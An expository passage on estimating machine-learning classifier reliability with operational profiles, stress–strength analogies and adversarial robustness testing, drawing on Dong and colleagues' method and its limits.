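Inputs also differ in how often they occur. An operational profile is a probability distribution over the inputs that a system will meet in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use one to estimate the probability that a classifier misclassifies its next input. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

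failure probability = Σ Op_i · λ_i,

where Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong.

Dong and colleagues estimate the local failure rate λ_i by assuming that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, sampling points from it and counting the errors. If one point in a thousand causes an error, λ_i is 0.001, even if the nearest error is very close to the centre of the cell, so λ_i does not measure boundary distance. They compare each prediction with the correct class, so a model that always predicts "dog" does not get a perfect score.

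The profile can decide which of two models is more reliable. Suppose the cells fall into three groups, with these invented failure rates:

| | Daylight | Dusk | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model K | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Model L | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2% |
| Share of inputs, sunny region | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of inputs, foggy region | 60% | 20% | 20% |

In the sunny region, K fails on 0.24% of inputs and L on 0.54%. In the foggy region, K fails on 2.26% and L on 0.86%. The models and their local failure rates are the same in both regions.

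Dong and colleagues choose the cell size from the separation between classes in the data, which serves as a shared normaliser, to keep each cell within one class. They demonstrate the method on points in a square divided into a 250 × 250 grid of cells. The plain average of the cells' failure rates was 0.30%. Weighting the rates by the operational profile raised the estimate to 0.49%, because many inputs fell near the decision boundary, where errors were common.

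The model's error rate on test data was 1.8%, more than three times the weighted estimate. If the test data follow the same profile, the two figures estimate the same probability and should differ only by sampling error. Dong and colleagues attribute the low average cell failure rate to the model's robustness, but in that case robustness would not explain the gap. One likely cause is how the method labels cells that contain no data. It takes a vote among the model's own predictions in the cell, so it records no errors there if the model gets the whole cell wrong. The 97.5% upper limit on the estimate was about 0.49%, so the calculated uncertainty did not cover an error of this kind.

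Pictures have too many possible cells to test them all. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues therefore compressed each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the profile from those, and tested a random sample of regions around the original pictures. Adversarial training raised the CIFAR-10 network's test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered its estimated failure probability. In a robot that recognised five traffic signs, the same kind of training reduced a standard detection score from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues take this as a warning that adversarial training can make a system less reliable if it reduces accuracy too much.

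Dong and colleagues derive the classifier's tolerable failure probability from the hazards of the whole system. For example, if an underwater inspection vehicle misclassifies an object, it can take a wrong path and come too close to a pipeline or cable. Suppose the operator accepts this outcome on one mission in 100,000, and it happens only if the classifier errs and an independent sonar also fails. If the sonar fails on one mission in 100, the classifier may err on at most one in 1,000. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the target for the whole vehicle on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but those data may be lacking.

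### Where the analogy breaks down

The stress–strength formula assumes that load and strength are independent, but an attacker chooses the load and can aim larger perturbations at weaker inputs. For the first product design, a correlation of −0.5 between load and strength raises the failure probability from 0.2% to 1.0%. An attacker who knows every item's strength can cause even more failures by applying just enough load to break each item, up to a maximum load. If that maximum is 80, the failure probability would be 2.3% for the first design and 21% for the second, the same as the share of each that would fail a proof test at that load. Against such an attacker, the failure probability depends on the maximum load, not the average. This supports testing classifiers at the largest perturbation size the threat model allows.

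Backup components also give less protection against an attacker. An early reliability model, which the Department of Defense traces to Germany's V-1 missile programme in the Second World War, multiplies the reliabilities of all the parts a system needs, so ten parts that are each 99% reliable give a system that is about 90% reliable. For backups, engineers multiply the failure rates instead. If two classifiers each fail on 10% of inputs, and the system fails only when both do, it fails on 1% of inputs, provided the failures are independent. But perturbations computed on one network often fool others, so both classifiers may fail on the same input. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of AI components without evidence of independence, and they cite an experiment in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

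A material's strength can decline under a constant load. *Electrical Degradation in Dielectric and Piezoelectric Oxides* (Yousefian, Akkopru-Akgun and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens in the insulating materials used in capacitors. Under a constant voltage, the current first falls and then stays steady for a long time. Eventually it rises as charged defects move through the material, and the insulator can fail at a voltage it had withstood until then.

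A fixed classifier does not wear out in this way. Unless the model has random components, a perturbed picture that it classifies correctly today will get the same answer after a million repetitions. A tester can therefore attack the same picture at every ε without the accumulated damage that complicates step-stress tests. Measured robustness falls when an attack runs for more steps, but only because the longer search finds more errors. Retraining moves the decision boundary, so Pan and colleagues treat it as a repair and call for new tests of whatever the change may have affected.

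Distance to the decision boundary can also be less informative than physical strength. Varshney notes that in regions with few or no training examples, the position of the boundary may depend entirely on assumptions built into the learning method. Distance is then a poor indicator of how much to trust a prediction, because an input in such a region may lie far from the boundary and still be misclassified.

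Few people measure the loads on classifiers, and this is the largest practical gap. The customary ε of 8/255, for example, is not based on a record of how often such changes occur. An operational profile is hard to estimate for images because the data cover very few of the enormous number of possible inputs. Training data can also give the wrong frequencies, since developers often collect similar numbers of examples for every class. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data with experts' help, adding simulated inputs and updating the profile while the system operates. Without such a profile for perturbations as well as inputs, a tester can report robust accuracy at several perturbation sizes but has no measured weights for combining the results into one failure probability.
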